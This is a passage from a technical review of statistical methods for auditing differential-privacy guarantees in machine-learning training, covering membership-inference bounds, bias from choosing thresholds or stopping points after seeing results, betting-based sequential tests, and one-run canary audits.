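In a simulated attack with error rates of 40% in both directions, their interval for ε was as narrow as the 2022 method's only when they assumed an attack strength s of at least 0.9. At lower and arguably more realistic strengths, it was much wider. So part of the precision of the 2022 interval's upper end came from an unstated assumption that no better attack was possible.

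For small networks trained on MNIST digits, with 20 different records and 100 models of each kind per record, the 90% credible interval for ε was 5.52 to 10.52 when training added no noise and always started from the same initial weights. Adding noise to the finished model and starting from random weights lowered the interval, as one would expect, to 1.00 to 2.12. The lower limit of 5.52 needs care because a perfect attack on 100 models of each kind can demonstrate an ε of at most 3.28. The excess over 3.28 comes from combining the 20 records and from the statistical model's assumptions about s. If the statistical model estimates that the attacks were weak, it gives a larger ε than they demonstrated. That larger ε may well be right, but it depends on attacks that nobody has carried out, so it cannot prove a violation.

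### Using what is known about the noise

Nasr and colleagues found a much larger saving by making an assumption about the algorithm. Many algorithms satisfy the same ε and δ but allow different combinations of TPR and FPR, and an audit that assumes nothing about the algorithm must allow for all of them. But the usual method of private training, DP-SGD, adds Gaussian (normally distributed) noise at each step, so the attacker's task at each step is like telling a normal distribution with mean 0 from one with mean μ, both with standard deviation 1. μ alone determines every achievable combination of error rates, so an auditor can measure common errors and calculate the rare ones.

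With upper confidence limits for the two error rates, the bound is

μ ≥ Φ⁻¹(1 − FPR) − Φ⁻¹(FNR)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the corresponding point of the standard normal distribution. For the perfect attack on ten models of each kind, both upper limits are 0.308, so μ is at least 1.00. At δ = 10⁻⁵ that corresponds to an ε of about 4.4. The same 20 models showed only 0.81 without the assumption.

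The assumption of Gaussian noise accounts for nearly all of that jump. An algorithm with ε = 2 and a different kind of noise could let an attack score 20 out of 20 about 8% of the time, so the result doesn't refute a claim of ε = 2 from a developer who never promised Gaussian noise. If the developer promised Gaussian noise with a stated μ, the bound tests that promise directly.

In one experiment with a worst-case dataset, the general method needed 100 million observations to come close to the true ε, while the Gaussian method needed 1,000. Nasr and colleagues also count each update during training as a trial. They can do this because their strongest attacker sees every update and can insert a gradient (the adjustment one example contributes to an update) of their own choosing. They then calculate the leak of the whole run from the leak per step, and need only two training runs.

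They compared the methods on a CIFAR-10 classifier with a proven ε of 8, at a 95% level:

| Method | Clopper–Pearson limits | Joint posterior |
|---|---|---|
| General (ε, δ) formula | 3.63 | 5.07 |
| Formula specific to the algorithm's noise | 5.80 | 7.09 |

All four bounds stay below 8, as they should if the code is correct. The threshold was chosen to give the best result on the same observations used to compute the bounds, which Nasr and colleagues acknowledge is technically invalid, a problem the next case covers.

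Audits with tighter bounds find more bugs. Nasr and colleagues planted three bugs in code with a claimed ε of 1.27. In the first, the code clipped the average gradient of a batch instead of each example's gradient. Every method detected a violation, but the general methods gave bounds below 10 and the Gaussian method gave one above 35. In the second, the random number generator could produce only 100 different noise patterns. The general formula missed this with both Clopper–Pearson limits and the joint posterior, but the Katz interval and the Gaussian method detected it. In the third, the noise was too small, though by less than in Backpropagation Clipping. The Gaussian method detected the violation when the true ε was 1.57, while the others still missed it at 2.17.

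The method can also give precise-looking numbers when its assumption is false. To test whether clipping alone protects privacy, Nasr and colleagues trained 1,000 models with a chosen image and 1,000 without it, all without noise. They report lower bounds on ε of 23.4 to 41.0, and note that the largest bound the method can give with that many models is 44.0. Without the Gaussian assumption, the largest possible Clopper–Pearson bound is 5.6. These models had no Gaussian noise, so the figures above 5.6 are extrapolations from an assumption that may not hold. The conclusion that clipping alone offers little protection is sound because the attack separated the two groups so well, but I would not read much into the difference between 23 and 41.

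### What published audits report

Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2025), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing*, reviewed 45 papers on such audits. Most of those that measured an attack's two error rates used Clopper–Pearson limits. A few used the Katz interval or credible intervals, and others used calculations designed for their own type of audit. Six papers gave no confidence intervals. Four more, including the one by Nasr and colleagues, estimated the full curve of error rates but gave an interval that is valid only for one point on it.

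The review also found that some audits report their results as ε and δ when they tested the Gaussian guarantee. A reader who doesn't know this cannot tell whether a bound of 4.4 came from a thousand models or from ten models and an assumption. Annamalai and colleagues propose a short "audit card" that states the guarantee tested, the attacker's access and the confidence level. It would be useful to add the number of models and all four counts, so that readers could recalculate the bound by a method they trust.

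The review goes too far in stating that if an auditor fails to refute a guarantee, users can be assured at some level of confidence that the code satisfies it. The confidence level limits how often an audit reports a violation that doesn't exist, not how often it misses a real one. Tramèr and colleagues were more careful, noting that if their image had failed to expose the bug, this would not have confirmed the guarantee, because differential privacy must hold for every possible record.

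Modi and colleagues show how large the gap between the proven and audited bounds can be. They added a filter to DP-SGD to remove suspicious training examples, including the mislabelled or unusual images that auditors tend to plant. The proven upper bound on ε stayed the same, but the audits' lower bounds fell to about zero. Either the filtered algorithm leaks far less than its proof allows, or the audits miss leakage, and Modi and colleagues say they can't tell which from their results.

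## Thresholds and stopping points chosen after seeing the results

Nasr and colleagues chose the attack threshold that gave the largest bound on ε for the very models they were auditing. In October 2026, Dorseuil and colleagues showed that other auditors had done the same, and recomputed the bounds with methods that account for this choice of threshold.

### Searching for the best threshold

Suppose an auditor trains ten models with a record and ten without it. The attack gives each model a score and labels it "member" if the score passes a threshold, but the scores are unrelated to whether the model was trained on the record. If the auditor fixes the threshold in advance at the middle of the score distribution, each label has a 50% chance of being right, and the probability that 15 or more of the 20 are right is 0.021. If the auditor instead tries every threshold and reports the most accurate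 one, that probability rises to 0.084.

The second figure comes from ranking the models from highest score to lowest and keeping a running total down the list, adding 1 for each model trained with the record and subtracting 1 for each model trained without it. The total at each point equals the number of correct labels a threshold there would give, minus ten. All 184,756 possible orders are equally probable, and the total reaches 5 in 15,504 of them.

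After a search for the best threshold, 15 correct labels are not significant but 16 are, because the best threshold gives 16 or more by chance only 2.6% of the time. In this example, an auditor who accounts for the search needs one more correct label than one who fixed the threshold in advance.

Audits that report a lower bound on ε have the same problem. At any one threshold, a 95% bound exceeds the true value in at most 5% of audits. Different thresholds fail in different audits, so the largest bound across thresholds is too high more often than the bound at any single threshold. Nasr and colleagues showed that every threshold gives the same ε when the noise is Gaussian, and later papers used this to justify searching for the threshold with the largest bound. Dorseuil and colleagues reply that the result holds only for the true error rates. Observed rates vary around the true ones by chance,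 and the search picks the threshold where chance raised the bound most.

### How often the largest bound is too high

Dorseuil and colleagues measured the effect by simulating audits in which they knew the true leak. Scores came from a normal distribution with mean 0 for models trained without the record and mean μ for models trained with it. They ran 10,000 audits for each setting and counted how often the largest 95% bound exceeded the true μ.

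| True μ | 100 models of each kind | 1,000 of each | 10,000 of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.3% | 8.2% | 13.4% |
| 1 | 2.9% | 9.0% | 16.4% |
| 2 | 1.8% | 8.9% | 19.4% |
| 4 | 0.0% | 3.4% | 15.3% |

The worst figure is almost four times the permitted 5%, but with 100 models of each kind, the uncorrected bounds stayed within the limit. This is probably because the usual bound assumes the worst for both error rates at once, which makes it very conservative. If the two rates are equally uncertain, a nominal 95% bound at a fixed threshold is too high only about 0.3% of the time, and in the simulations it was too high at most 0.29% of the time. Searching for a threshold made the bounds too high more often, and in the larger samples this happened well over 5% of the time. A sharper method, such as one that treats the error rates jointly, is less conservative and so leaves less margin for searching.

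Training more models makes the false alarms more frequent but smaller, because the largest bound moves closer to the true value.

The fourfold excess comes from this simulation, although Dorseuil and colleagues present it in their abstract as a finding about earlier audits. They did not measure how often the bounds were wrong for real models, where the true leak is unknown. The simulation also used the best possible attack. Most real attacks are weaker, so even an inflated bound usually stays below the proven limit, which makes the error hard to notice.

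### Six audits recomputed

Dorseuil and colleagues repeated the main experiments of six papers and changed only the calculation of the bound. Two of the papers share an author with the re-analysis.

Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea (2020) audited a small image classifier and chose their threshold on separate models, which is valid. The other five papers searched for a threshold or a number of guesses without correcting for the search. Besides Nasr and colleagues, they are Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024), who started training from the weights most favourable to the attacker, and Cebere, Bellet and Papernot (2025), whose attacker sees only the initial and final models. Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023) and Mahloujifar, Melis and Chaudhuri (2025) audited a single training run, so they searched over the number of guesses. Three of the five, including Nasr and colleagues, acknowledged the problem.

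The table gives average lower bounds over 16 repetitions, first by the paper's own method and then by the best valid one.

| Audit | Claimed ε of 1 | Largest claimed ε tested |
|---|---|---|
| Jagielski and colleagues (valid) | 0.15 → 0.20 | 0.94 → 1.10 (claim of 8) |
| Nasr and colleagues | 0.54 → 0.04 | 14.08 → 11.95 (claim of 16) |
| Annamalai and De Cristofaro | 0.63 → 0.16 | 9.14 → 8.06 (claim of 10) |
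| Cebere and colleagues | 0.72 → 0.49 | 20.02 → 18.94 (claim of 24) |
| Steinke and colleagues | 0.55 → 0.36 | 3.57 → 3.09 (claim of 8) |
| Mahloujifar and colleagues | 0.70 → 0.47 | 5.18 → 4.39 (claim of 8) |

The valid bounds for the five uncorrected audits were 5% to 93% smaller, with the largest relative drops where the claimed ε was small. A more efficient method raised the bounds for the audit that was already valid by 16% to 40%.

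The valid methods are very cautious, with bounds that were too high in less than half a percent of the simulated audits. Part of each reduction therefore reflects this caution rather than inflation in the original bound. On the other hand, the table shows whichever valid method did best, and an auditor has to pick one beforehand. Dorseuil and colleagues warn that reporting the best of several valid bounds is another form of selection.

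They still regard the old figures as informative estimates of leakage, but not as certified lower bounds. The difference matters for the claim that the mathematical analysis of private training is nearly tight. For claimed values of 4 and above, the uncorrected bounds of Nasr and colleagues reached 78% to 88% of the proven limit, while the corrected bounds reached only 46% to 75%.

### What the remedies cost when models are few

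The simplest remedy is to fix the threshold before the audit, using theory or earlier work. This requires no statistical correction, but a poorly chosen threshold weakens the attack.

A safer choice is to set the threshold on separate calibration models. Tramèr and colleagues used 26,000 models to choose which of 25 images to plant and another 2,000 to choose the threshold, then trained new models for the audit. The image also had to be chosen on separate models, because the best result among 25 images is partly due to luck. Their models trained quickly, but an auditor with only 40 models cannot set many aside for these choices.

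Five-fold splitting wastes less data. The auditor divides the scores into five parts, chooses a threshold on one part and computes a bound from the other four. After doing this for each part, the auditor reports the largest of the five bounds. Each bound must hold at 99% confidence so that all five hold together at 95%. Dorseuil and colleagues believe no earlier privacy audit used this method.

Another option is to list a grid of thresholds in advance, apply the Bonferroni correction for their number, and report the best of them.

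A simultaneous band covers every threshold at once, so it needs no grid. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality guarantees that, with n independent scores and probability at least 97.5%, the true error rate at every threshold is at most

observed rate + √(ln(40)/(2n))

Using this limit for both error rates gives a 95% bound on ε. The table compares the remedies for a perfect attack, ignoring δ and assuming the chosen threshold separates all the models.

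| Largest ε shown at 95% confidence | 20 models of each kind | 100 of each | 1,000 of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold fixed in advance | 1.60 | 3.28 | 5.60 |
| Grid of ten thresholds | 1.05 | 2.78 | 5.11 |
| Five-fold splitting | 0.94 | 2.68 | 5.01 |
| Half the models used for calibration | 0.81 | 2.57 | 4.91 |
| DKW band | 0.83 | 1.85 | 3.10 |

For a perfect attack on many models, setting half of the models aside to choose the threshold lowers the bound by 0.69, while using a grid of ten thresholds lowers it by 0.49. The grid lowers the bound less as long as it has no more than about 40 thresholds. But this calculation overstates the grid's advantage, because an auditor who doesn't know the scale of the scores may need many thresholds to include a good one. In the six recomputed audits, the grid was never the best method.

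The DKW band does badly here because its margin is the same at every threshold. With 100 models the margin is 0.136, even at a threshold with no false positives, where the Clopper–Pearson limit is 0.036. The attack on Backpropagation Clipping depended on false positives being rare, and the DKW band would have lowered the attack's 95% bound from 3.2 to about 2.0.

The DKW band does better when thresholds in the middle of the range are just as informative, as they are under the Gaussian formula. It gave the best valid bounds in most of the recomputed audits that used this formula and trained many models. Five-fold splitting was best for Jagielski and colleagues' audit, which used the general formula, and for the largest claimed values in two of the others. The DKW band does not apply to audits of a single training run because the scores are not independent. For those audits, five-fold splitting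 and a separate calibration set shared first place. Five-fold splitting was first or second in every experiment, and Dorseuil and colleagues suggest it as a default.

Some recent audits take precautions against choices made after seeing the results. Michel and colleagues set a grid of thresholds on separate runs and corrected for how many it contained. *Canaries in the Bank* describes attacks that were frozen before the final trials. Its overall error rate of 5% covers five canaries per attack and four confidence limits per canary. Two limits per canary would have been enough, since they determine the other two.

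### Did Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues make this error?

Dorseuil and colleagues list the Bayesian audit by Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues among several that "appear to report" the best threshold without a correction. Dorseuil and colleagues did not recompute that audit, and they leave credible intervals to future work.

In the 2022 text of the Bayesian paper, Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues write that they searched for the threshold setting with the largest lower bound "in a preprocessing step", using records chosen in the same way as those in the audit. They do not make clear whether this step used the audited models or separate ones. The criticism is right only if it used the audited models, since a credible interval that ignores the search is also too optimistic.

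The paper does not specify which models the search used. Its count of 1,111 trained models per setting covers only the runs being compared, with none set aside for the search. But the count may be incomplete, because it also omits models that the paper mentions training to find the most vulnerable records. The paper therefore reports too little to show whether the search was valid.

### Stopping when the result looks good

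Choosing the number of trials after seeing the results is the same error. The researcher looks at many possible end points and reports the one where the evidence was strongest.

The distinguisher that got 8 of 10 right has a p-value of 0.055. If the researcher runs one more trial and it succeeds, the p-value for 9 of 11 is 0.033. That figure is correct only if the researcher had planned to run 11 trials. If the eleventh guess had been wrong, the researcher might have run two more trials, and two successes would have given 10 of 13, with a p-value of 0.046.

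Suppose the researcher checks the one-sided exact test after every trial, stops as soon as the p-value is 0.05 or less, and gives up after 20 trials. Following every possible sequence of right and wrong guesses gives the probability that a pure guesser has been declared significant by each point:

| Trials so far | Count that first becomes significant | Cumulative false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
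| 5 | 5 of 5 | 3.1% |
| 8 | 7 of 8 | 5.1% |
| 11 | 9 of 11 | 6.3% |
| 13 | 10 of 13 | 7.9% |
| 16 | 12 of 16 | 8.8% |
| 18 | 13 of 18 | 9.9% |

A single test after 20 trials has a false-positive rate of 2.1%. Testing after every trial makes a false alarm nearly five times as likely by that point, and the rate keeps rising as trials continue. In *Sequential Auditing for f-Differential Privacy*, Kutta, Dunsche and colleagues (2026) simulated a researcher who repeats a two-sided 5% t-test after every new observation. About 24% of their 1,000 simulations had produced a false alarm by 200 observations, and the rate approaches 100% if testing never ends. Checking less often reduces false alarms but doesn't bring the rate down to 5%. With large samples, five evenly spaced checks at the 5% level give a false-positive rate of about 14%, and ten give about 19%.

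A researcher who knows the number of checks in advance can correct for it, just as they would for the number of thresholds in a grid. Otherwise, they need a test that stays valid however often they check the results.

### Betting against a fair coin

Tests that stay valid at every stopping point are called anytime-valid. One way to build them is to treat the experiment as a gamble against the claim that a distinguisher's guesses are no better than fair coin tosses. The researcher starts with 1 unit of money and bets half of the current amount on each guess being right. A correct guess multiplies the money by 1.5 and a wrong one multiplies it by 0.5.

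If the sceptic is right, the bet is fair, because the average of 1.5 and 0.5 is 1. Whenever the researcher stops, their expected money is therefore at most the 1 unit they started with. Suppose they stop on reaching 20 units, and do so with probability q. Their expected money is then at least 20q, which cannot exceed 1, so q is at most 1/20. This result is Ville's inequality. It lets the researcher check the results after every trial, reject chance on reaching 20 units, and still have a false-positive rate of at most 5%.

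The price is that the test needs stronger evidence. Seven straight successes give 17.1 units and eight give 25.6, so the researcher needs eight, whereas a fixed test with five trials needs five. The table shows the fewest successes that leave the researcher with 20 units or more after a given number of trials. (They may also have reached 20 earlier and stopped.)

| Trials | Fixed one-sided test | Betting half each time |
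|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | impossible |
| 8 | 7 | 8 |
| 10 | 9 | 10 |
| 20 | 15 | 16 |
| 50 | 32 | 35 |
| 100 | 59 | 66 |

Nine successes in 10 trials give 19.2 units, which just misses the threshold. Fifteen in 20 give 13.7, which equals the largest possible Bayes factor for that count because betting half each time is equivalent to comparing a success probability of 0.75 with 0.5. A researcher who stops at 13.7 units can resume betting with them later without losing the guarantee, which no fixed test allows.

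The size of the bet affects how many trials are needed. Someone who stakes everything doubles their money with each success and passes 20 times the starting amount after five in a row, but a single failure leaves them with nothing. If the success probability is 0.75, the best fixed fraction to bet is half, and reaching 20 times the starting amount takes about 23 trials on average. If the probability is 0.6, a researcher who bets half tends to lose money even though the signal is real. The best fraction is then a fifth, and reaching the same target takes about 150 trials. A test with a fixed number of trials needs 25 and 155 trials for 80% power at these two strengths, so the freedom to choose when to stop need not require many extra trials if the researcher bets well. Since nobody knows the signal's strength beforehand, practical methods adjust the bet as results come in, but they must set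 each bet before seeing the result it applies to.

*Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, describes an e-value as a bettor's winnings in a game of this kind. The review also covers confidence sequences, which are intervals that are valid at every sample size simultaneously. It explains that Bayes factors are immune to optional stopping only under certain conditions on the prior and the hypotheses, contrary to the common belief that they always are. The fair-coin case meets these conditions. If only chance is at work and the researcher fixed the prior beforehand, the probability that a Bayes factor against p = 1/2 ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20.

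### Privacy audits that stop early

Early stopping is attractive for privacy audits because a gross bug may show up long before a planned sample is complete. González, Dulce Rubio and colleagues (2025), in *Sequentially Auditing Differential Privacy*, turned the betting test into such an audit. At each step the auditor obtains one output X produced with the record and one output Y produced without it, and updates the money by

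new amount = old amount × (1 + λ · [f(X) − f(Y) − τ])

Here f is a function that tends to be larger for outputs produced with the record, λ sets the size of the bet, and τ is the largest average difference between f(X) and f(Y) that the claimed ε and δ permit. If the claim is true, the auditor's expected gain is at most zero. The method learns f and λ from earlier outputs only, so the auditor can use each output first to test the claim and then to improve the next bet, without setting aside separate data for calibration.

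González and colleagues tried the audit on programs that add random noise to an average before releasing it. Four of the programs had bugs that broke a claimed ε of 0.01. The audit caught three of them every time, after 192 to 331 observations on average, and caught the fourth in 85% of runs, after about 1,140. An earlier test with a fixed sample size, based on the same kind of statistic, had missed two of these bugs with 500,000 observations. At a claimed ε of 0.1, the audit caught three bugs nearly every time with fewer than 1,000 observations, but it caught the fourth in only 5% of runs.

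There were no false alarms in 20 runs of each correct program. Those runs alone would show only that the false-alarm rate is below 13.9%, so the assurance comes from Ville's inequality.

They also audited DP-SGD while it was running, giving the auditor the same access to the updates as Nasr and colleagues. For a version without privacy protection, the test rejected a claimed ε of 0.01 per update after an average of 60 observations, less than one training run. The lower bound on ε then grew slowly, to 0.43 after 250 observations and 0.59 after 2,500.

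The method's main weakness is that it needs many observations when the claimed ε is large. As ε rises, τ approaches 1.414, the largest difference that any two sources can show. At ε = 8 the gap between τ and this maximum is about 0.001. The number of observations needed grows with the inverse square of the gap, so detecting even a program with no privacy could take on the order of a million observations. González and colleagues report difficulties when ε is above about 0.6. The audit also tests only one fixed pair of datasets.

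Kutta and colleagues avoid this limit by comparing an attack's two error rates directly with the full curve of error rates that the guarantee allows. On two of the four buggy programs, their audit needed far fewer observations:

| Buggy program | Claimed ε | González and colleagues | Kutta and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.01 | 264 | 61 |
| Laplace noise | 0.01 | 331 | 81 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.1 | 562 | 72 |
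| Laplace noise | 0.1 | 920 | 115 |

They caution that the two audits test different quantities and that their own audit will not always be faster. The comparison also omits the other two programs, including the one González and colleagues found hardest to catch.

The saving comes with a weaker guarantee than Ville's inequality, which holds exactly for any number of observations. Kutta and colleagues approximate the running error rates by a continuous random path (Brownian motion), and this approximation is accurate only once the initial sample is large enough. They consider about 50 observations sufficient. In 1,000 simulated audits of each correct program, at most 2.1% raised a false alarm, which supports the approximation for programs like these. An auditor who stops after 60 observations of a different algorithm depends much more on the approximation being accurate.

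Kutta and colleagues also applied their audit to an image classifier trained once with 10,000 canaries. The proven guarantee was μ = 1.4, or an ε of about 6.6. They drew 250 random resamples of the canary scores and tested several claims on each. The audit never rejected the true guarantee. It rejected a false claim of μ = 1.1 in over 99.5% of resamples, using fewer than 3,000 scores on average, and a claim of μ = 0.8 after a few hundred scores. All 250 resamples came from the same trained model, so they show how many scores the audit needs for that model but not how results would vary between training runs. The theory also assumes the canary scores are independent. Kutta and colleagues placed each canary on a different coordinate of the gradient to reduce interference, but they do not claim that the audit is valid under arbitrary dependence.

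## Many guesses about a single trained model

Kutta and colleagues' audit of a single trained classifier assumes that canary scores are independent. Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023) proved in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* that a simpler test is valid without this assumption. Their test makes an audit possible when the developer can train only one model.

The auditor prepares m canaries and tosses a fair coin for each to decide whether it goes into the training data. After training, the auditor gives each canary a score that tends to be higher if the canary was included, such as the drop in the model's loss on it. The auditor guesses "included" for the highest scores and "left out" for the lowest, and may abstain on the rest.

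These guesses are not independent, because they all concern the same model. For example, a program might publish its whole training set in one run out of ten and nothing in the others. An auditor with 100 canaries would get all 100 right in the runs that publish and about 50 right in the rest. The average is 55, but a binomial count with that average would almost never reach 100. Clopper–Pearson limits assume independent trials, so they don't apply to such counts.

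### Revealing the coins one at a time

The test is valid because the coins are independent, even though the guesses are not. The proof is simplest for pure ε-differential privacy, where δ is 0.

Take the trained model as given, which also fixes every guess, and reveal the coins one by one. Before training, each coin had even odds. Under the guarantee, including a record changes the probability of ending up with this particular model by a factor of at most e^ε, whatever the other coins were. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a canary was included are then at most e^ε to 1, and so are the odds that it was left out. Each guess is therefore right with probability at most

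e^ε/(1 + e^ε)

This limit holds regardless of how the earlier coins fell. For every v, the probability of v or more correct guesses out of r is therefore at most the probability of v or more successes in a binomial distribution with r trials and this limit as the success probability.

An auditor can use the exact binomial test with e^ε/(1 + e^ε) as the chance rate. At ε = 0 this rate is 1/2, which is why the cipher tests were valid even though all the guesses in a run came from one network and one key. No lower rate is valid in general, because an algorithm that reports each coin truthfully with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε) satisfies the guarantee.

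| Claimed ε (δ = 0) | Highest possible success probability | Fewest correct guesses out of 100 that refute the claim at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 59 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 71 |
| 1 | 73% | 81 |
| 2 | 88% | 94 |
| 3 | 95% | 99 |
| 4 | 98% | impossible |

### 75 correct guesses out of 100

Steinke and colleagues give an example in which an auditor guesses on all 100 canaries and gets 75 right. The highest success probability that ε = ln 3 (about 1.10) allows is 0.75, so ln 3 is the natural estimate of ε. But an algorithm with ε = ln 3 could produce 75 or more correct guesses 55.3% of the time, and one with a somewhat smaller ε could easily do so too, so the estimate is not a lower bound.

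For a lower bound, the auditor takes the one-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson bound on the success probability, here L = 0.669, and converts it:

ε ≥ ln(L/(1 − L)) = 0.702

Fifteen correct guesses out of 20 would support only ε ≥ 0.18. Getting all 20 right would support ε ≥ 1.82, the same bound that the exact joint test gave for an attack that labelled 20 separate models correctly. Under pure differential privacy, 20 guesses about one model can therefore support the same lower bound on ε as one guess about each of 20 models, if the attack works equally well in both settings.

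The largest bound that r guesses can support is about ln(r/3). With 5,000 guesses, this is 7.4, so refuting a claim of ε = 8 would take about 8,900 guesses, all correct.

### The correction for δ

A positive δ allows an algorithm to exceed the ε limit occasionally, for example by publishing a coin outright. Steinke and colleagues show that the expected number of correct guesses gained in this way is at most 2mδ. The worst algorithm would save them up for a few runs, since it could add i correct guesses with probability 2mδ/i. The corrected p-value for v correct guesses allows for the most damaging choice of i:

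p = P(W ≥ v) + 2mδ · max over i of [P(W ≥ v − i) − P(W ≥ v)]/i

where W is the binomial count from the pure case. With 100 canaries and δ = 10⁻⁴, the allowance 2mδ is only 0.02 of a guess, and the bound for 75 correct guesses falls from 0.702 to 0.699.

The allowance depends on the total number of canaries, including those the auditor abstains on. If the auditor guesses only on the 100 clearest of 1,000 canaries, the same 75 correct guesses give a bound of 0.673.

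### Abstaining from uncertain guesses

Abstaining usually raises the bound because the remaining guesses are more accurate. Suppose the auditor who got 75 of 100 right had instead planned to guess only on the 20 most extreme scores and got 19 right. With δ = 0, the bound would be 1.29 instead of 0.70.

Steinke and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with 100,000 simulated canaries. Each score is normally distributed with standard deviation 2, and its mean is 1 if the canary was included and −1 if not. The true ε is 4.38 at δ = 10⁻⁵. Guessing on every canary would give 69% correct guesses and a lower bound on ε of about 0.8. They got their best bound, 2.675, by guessing on only 1,510 canaries, and 1,439 of those guesses were right.

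That is still far below 4.38, mainly because only about five of the 100,000 canaries would have a score that reveals as much as ε = 4.38 permits. Sampling error accounts for less of the gap, since an accuracy of 1,439 in 1,510 corresponds to an ε of only 3.0 even before any correction.

With δ = 0, the auditor may choose the number of guesses after seeing the scores, because the proof takes the model as given. The choice must not depend on which guesses were right, but Steinke and colleagues let it do so when they tried several numbers of guesses and reported the best result.

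Before the correction by Dorseuil and colleagues, one training run with 5,000 canaries on the CIFAR-10 photographs gave bounds of 0.7, 1.2, 1.8 and 3.5 for proven ε values of 1, 2, 4 and 8. The auditor could see every update and insert artificial gradients. The canaries reduced accuracy only slightly. The model with ε = 8 scored 76%, compared with 78% without an audit. An auditor who could insert only real images and see only the final model got weaker results. Adding canaries improved the results at first and then worsened them, probably because the model could not memorise every canary.

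### Treating several samples per model as independent

Before this proof existed, Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues tested a shortcut for their joint Bayesian estimate of ε. They planted several records in each model and analysed the guesses as if each came from its own model, although they knew the guesses were not independent. They compared the results of dividing 1,000 samples evenly among 1,000, 100, 10 and 1 models.

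| Training and records | 90% interval with one sample per model | Error with several samples per model |
|---|---|---|
| Images, private training, random records | 0.005 to 0.17 | at most 0.001 |
| Images, private training, most exposed records | 0.15 to 6.4 | 0.05 with 10 or 100; large with 1,000 |
| Text, private training | 0.22 to 7.0 | at most 0.07 |
| Text, no private training | 1.08 to 2.7 | 0.12 with 10; larger with more |

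Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues conclude that the shortcut generally works for models trained with differential privacy and can reduce computing by two to three orders of magnitude, but the first column makes this less convincing. The closest agreement came where the attack found almost nothing, so every version of the estimate was near zero. In the other two private settings, the interval was so wide that agreement with it is weak evidence. Only the last setting had a clear signal to reproduce, and the shortcut substantially underestimated ε there. Each result for 1,000 samples per model also comes from a single model, and another model might have agreed better or worse.

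The binomial proof justifies making many guesses about one model because it limits the number of correct guesses that a private algorithm can produce. It does not justify analysing those guesses with the joint posterior or Clopper–Pearson limits. Both require independent estimates of the error rates over all training runs, which guesses about one model do not provide. The auditing toolkit *PrivacyGuard* (2025) includes a separate method for one-run attacks for this reason.

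### Leaks that one run misses

A one-run bound can be valid and still be far too low, however many guesses the auditor makes. Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett (2026), in *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?*, a revision of a 2025 paper, identify three causes. They illustrate each with an algorithm that has no privacy guarantee at all, so its true ε is infinite:

- One algorithm publishes a single record chosen at random. The auditor learns one coin and has to guess the others, so the share of correct guesses approaches 1/2 as the number of guesses grows.
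- Another publishes everything with probability p and otherwise nothing. The best possible auditor is right on an average share of 1/2 + p/2. If p is 0.01, 99 audits in 100 find nothing.
- The third publishes only whether the number of included records is odd or even. Someone who knew all the other coins could work out the last one with certainty, but the auditor knows none of them and can only guess.

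The third problem, interference, is the most important for DP-SGD, the usual method of private training, because each update sums the contributions of many records. Steinke and colleagues avoided it by giving each canary its own coordinate of the gradient. Keinan and colleagues found that letting a few canaries share each coordinate works better, because more canaries provide more extreme scores to choose from. In simulations with a true ε of 2 and 100 guesses, the average bound was 0.49 with one canary per coordinate and 0.62 with eight. With still more canaries, interference outweighed the benefit.

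Sampling error accounts for only part of the shortfall. If the guesses had been as accurate as ε = 2 allows, about 88 of 100 would have been right and the bound would have been about 1.5.

Keinan and colleagues also propose telling the auditor the true coin after each guess. If several canaries share a coordinate, the auditor can then subtract the known ones from the total before guessing the next. The test remains valid because, as in the original, the limit on each guess holds whatever the earlier coins were. In a simulation of a single training step, the ordinary bounds fell as the number of canaries sharing a coordinate rose above five, while the adaptive bounds kept rising.

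In *Detectability without Interference*, Dagréou, Dorseuil and colleagues (2026) instead optimise the canaries so that each is easy to detect but has little effect on the others' scores.

### Can a better formula close the gap?

Some of the shortfall comes from the formula that turns guesses into a bound. In *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission*, Xiang, Wang and Wang (2025) treat each coin as a bit sent through a noisy channel, with the training algorithm as the noise. Differential privacy then limits how reliably the bits can get through. They ask whether an auditor could reach any level of confidence by adding canaries to one run. Their answer is that more canaries reduce sampling error, but interference can bias the result downwards. Their method gives tight bounds, which approach the true ε. In a later paper, the same three researchers and two colleagues say that these results hold only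 if the guesses are independent.

That later paper, *Tight Privacy Audit in One Run* (Xiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), aims to remove the restriction. It tests the full curve of error rates claimed for an algorithm, not just one pair of ε and δ. It also accounts for how the auditor chose the guesses, using the curve to calculate the expected accuracy of the selected guesses. An auditor who guesses on only the most extreme of a vast number of scores should almost certainly be right, so a correct guess is weaker evidence of a violation than it would be under the older formula.

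In simulations that added independent Gaussian noise to each coin, the resulting bounds approached the true ε as the number of canaries grew, which the older formula's bounds never did. The difference was greatest for large δ. In a test with ε = 3.2 and δ = 0.01, the older formula gave no useful bound with more than 100 canaries because of its allowance for δ. With 200 canaries and 40 guesses, all of them correct, the formula still gives a p-value of about 0.15 against ε = 0.

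These results are consistent with those of Keinan and colleagues, who also prove that one run is enough for algorithms that process each record separately. A better formula can use information that the older one left unused for such algorithms, but it cannot restore information that interference has removed from the model.

The new method's guarantee is weaker than the paper states, however. Its main theorem is that no algorithm with a given error curve can beat one that leaks each coin independently. This is false for some algorithms when δ is positive. Suppose an algorithm leaks nothing in 80% of runs and reveals each coin with probability 1/20 in the other 20%. Overall, each coin is revealed with probability 1/100, so the algorithm satisfies ε = 0 with δ = 0.01. With 10,000 canaries, an auditor gets about 5,250 right in a leaky run. Independent leaks would give about 5,050, with a standard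 deviation of 50, so the new test would reject the true guarantee in about 20% of audits, four times the permitted rate.

Steinke and colleagues had described an algorithm of this kind to explain why their correction for δ cannot be improved much. They doubted that real training behaves this way. If they are right, as they may well be, the newer bounds are probably better estimates of the leak. But an auditor who uses them to accuse a developer assumes that leaks do not cluster in particular runs, and cannot test that assumption with a single run.

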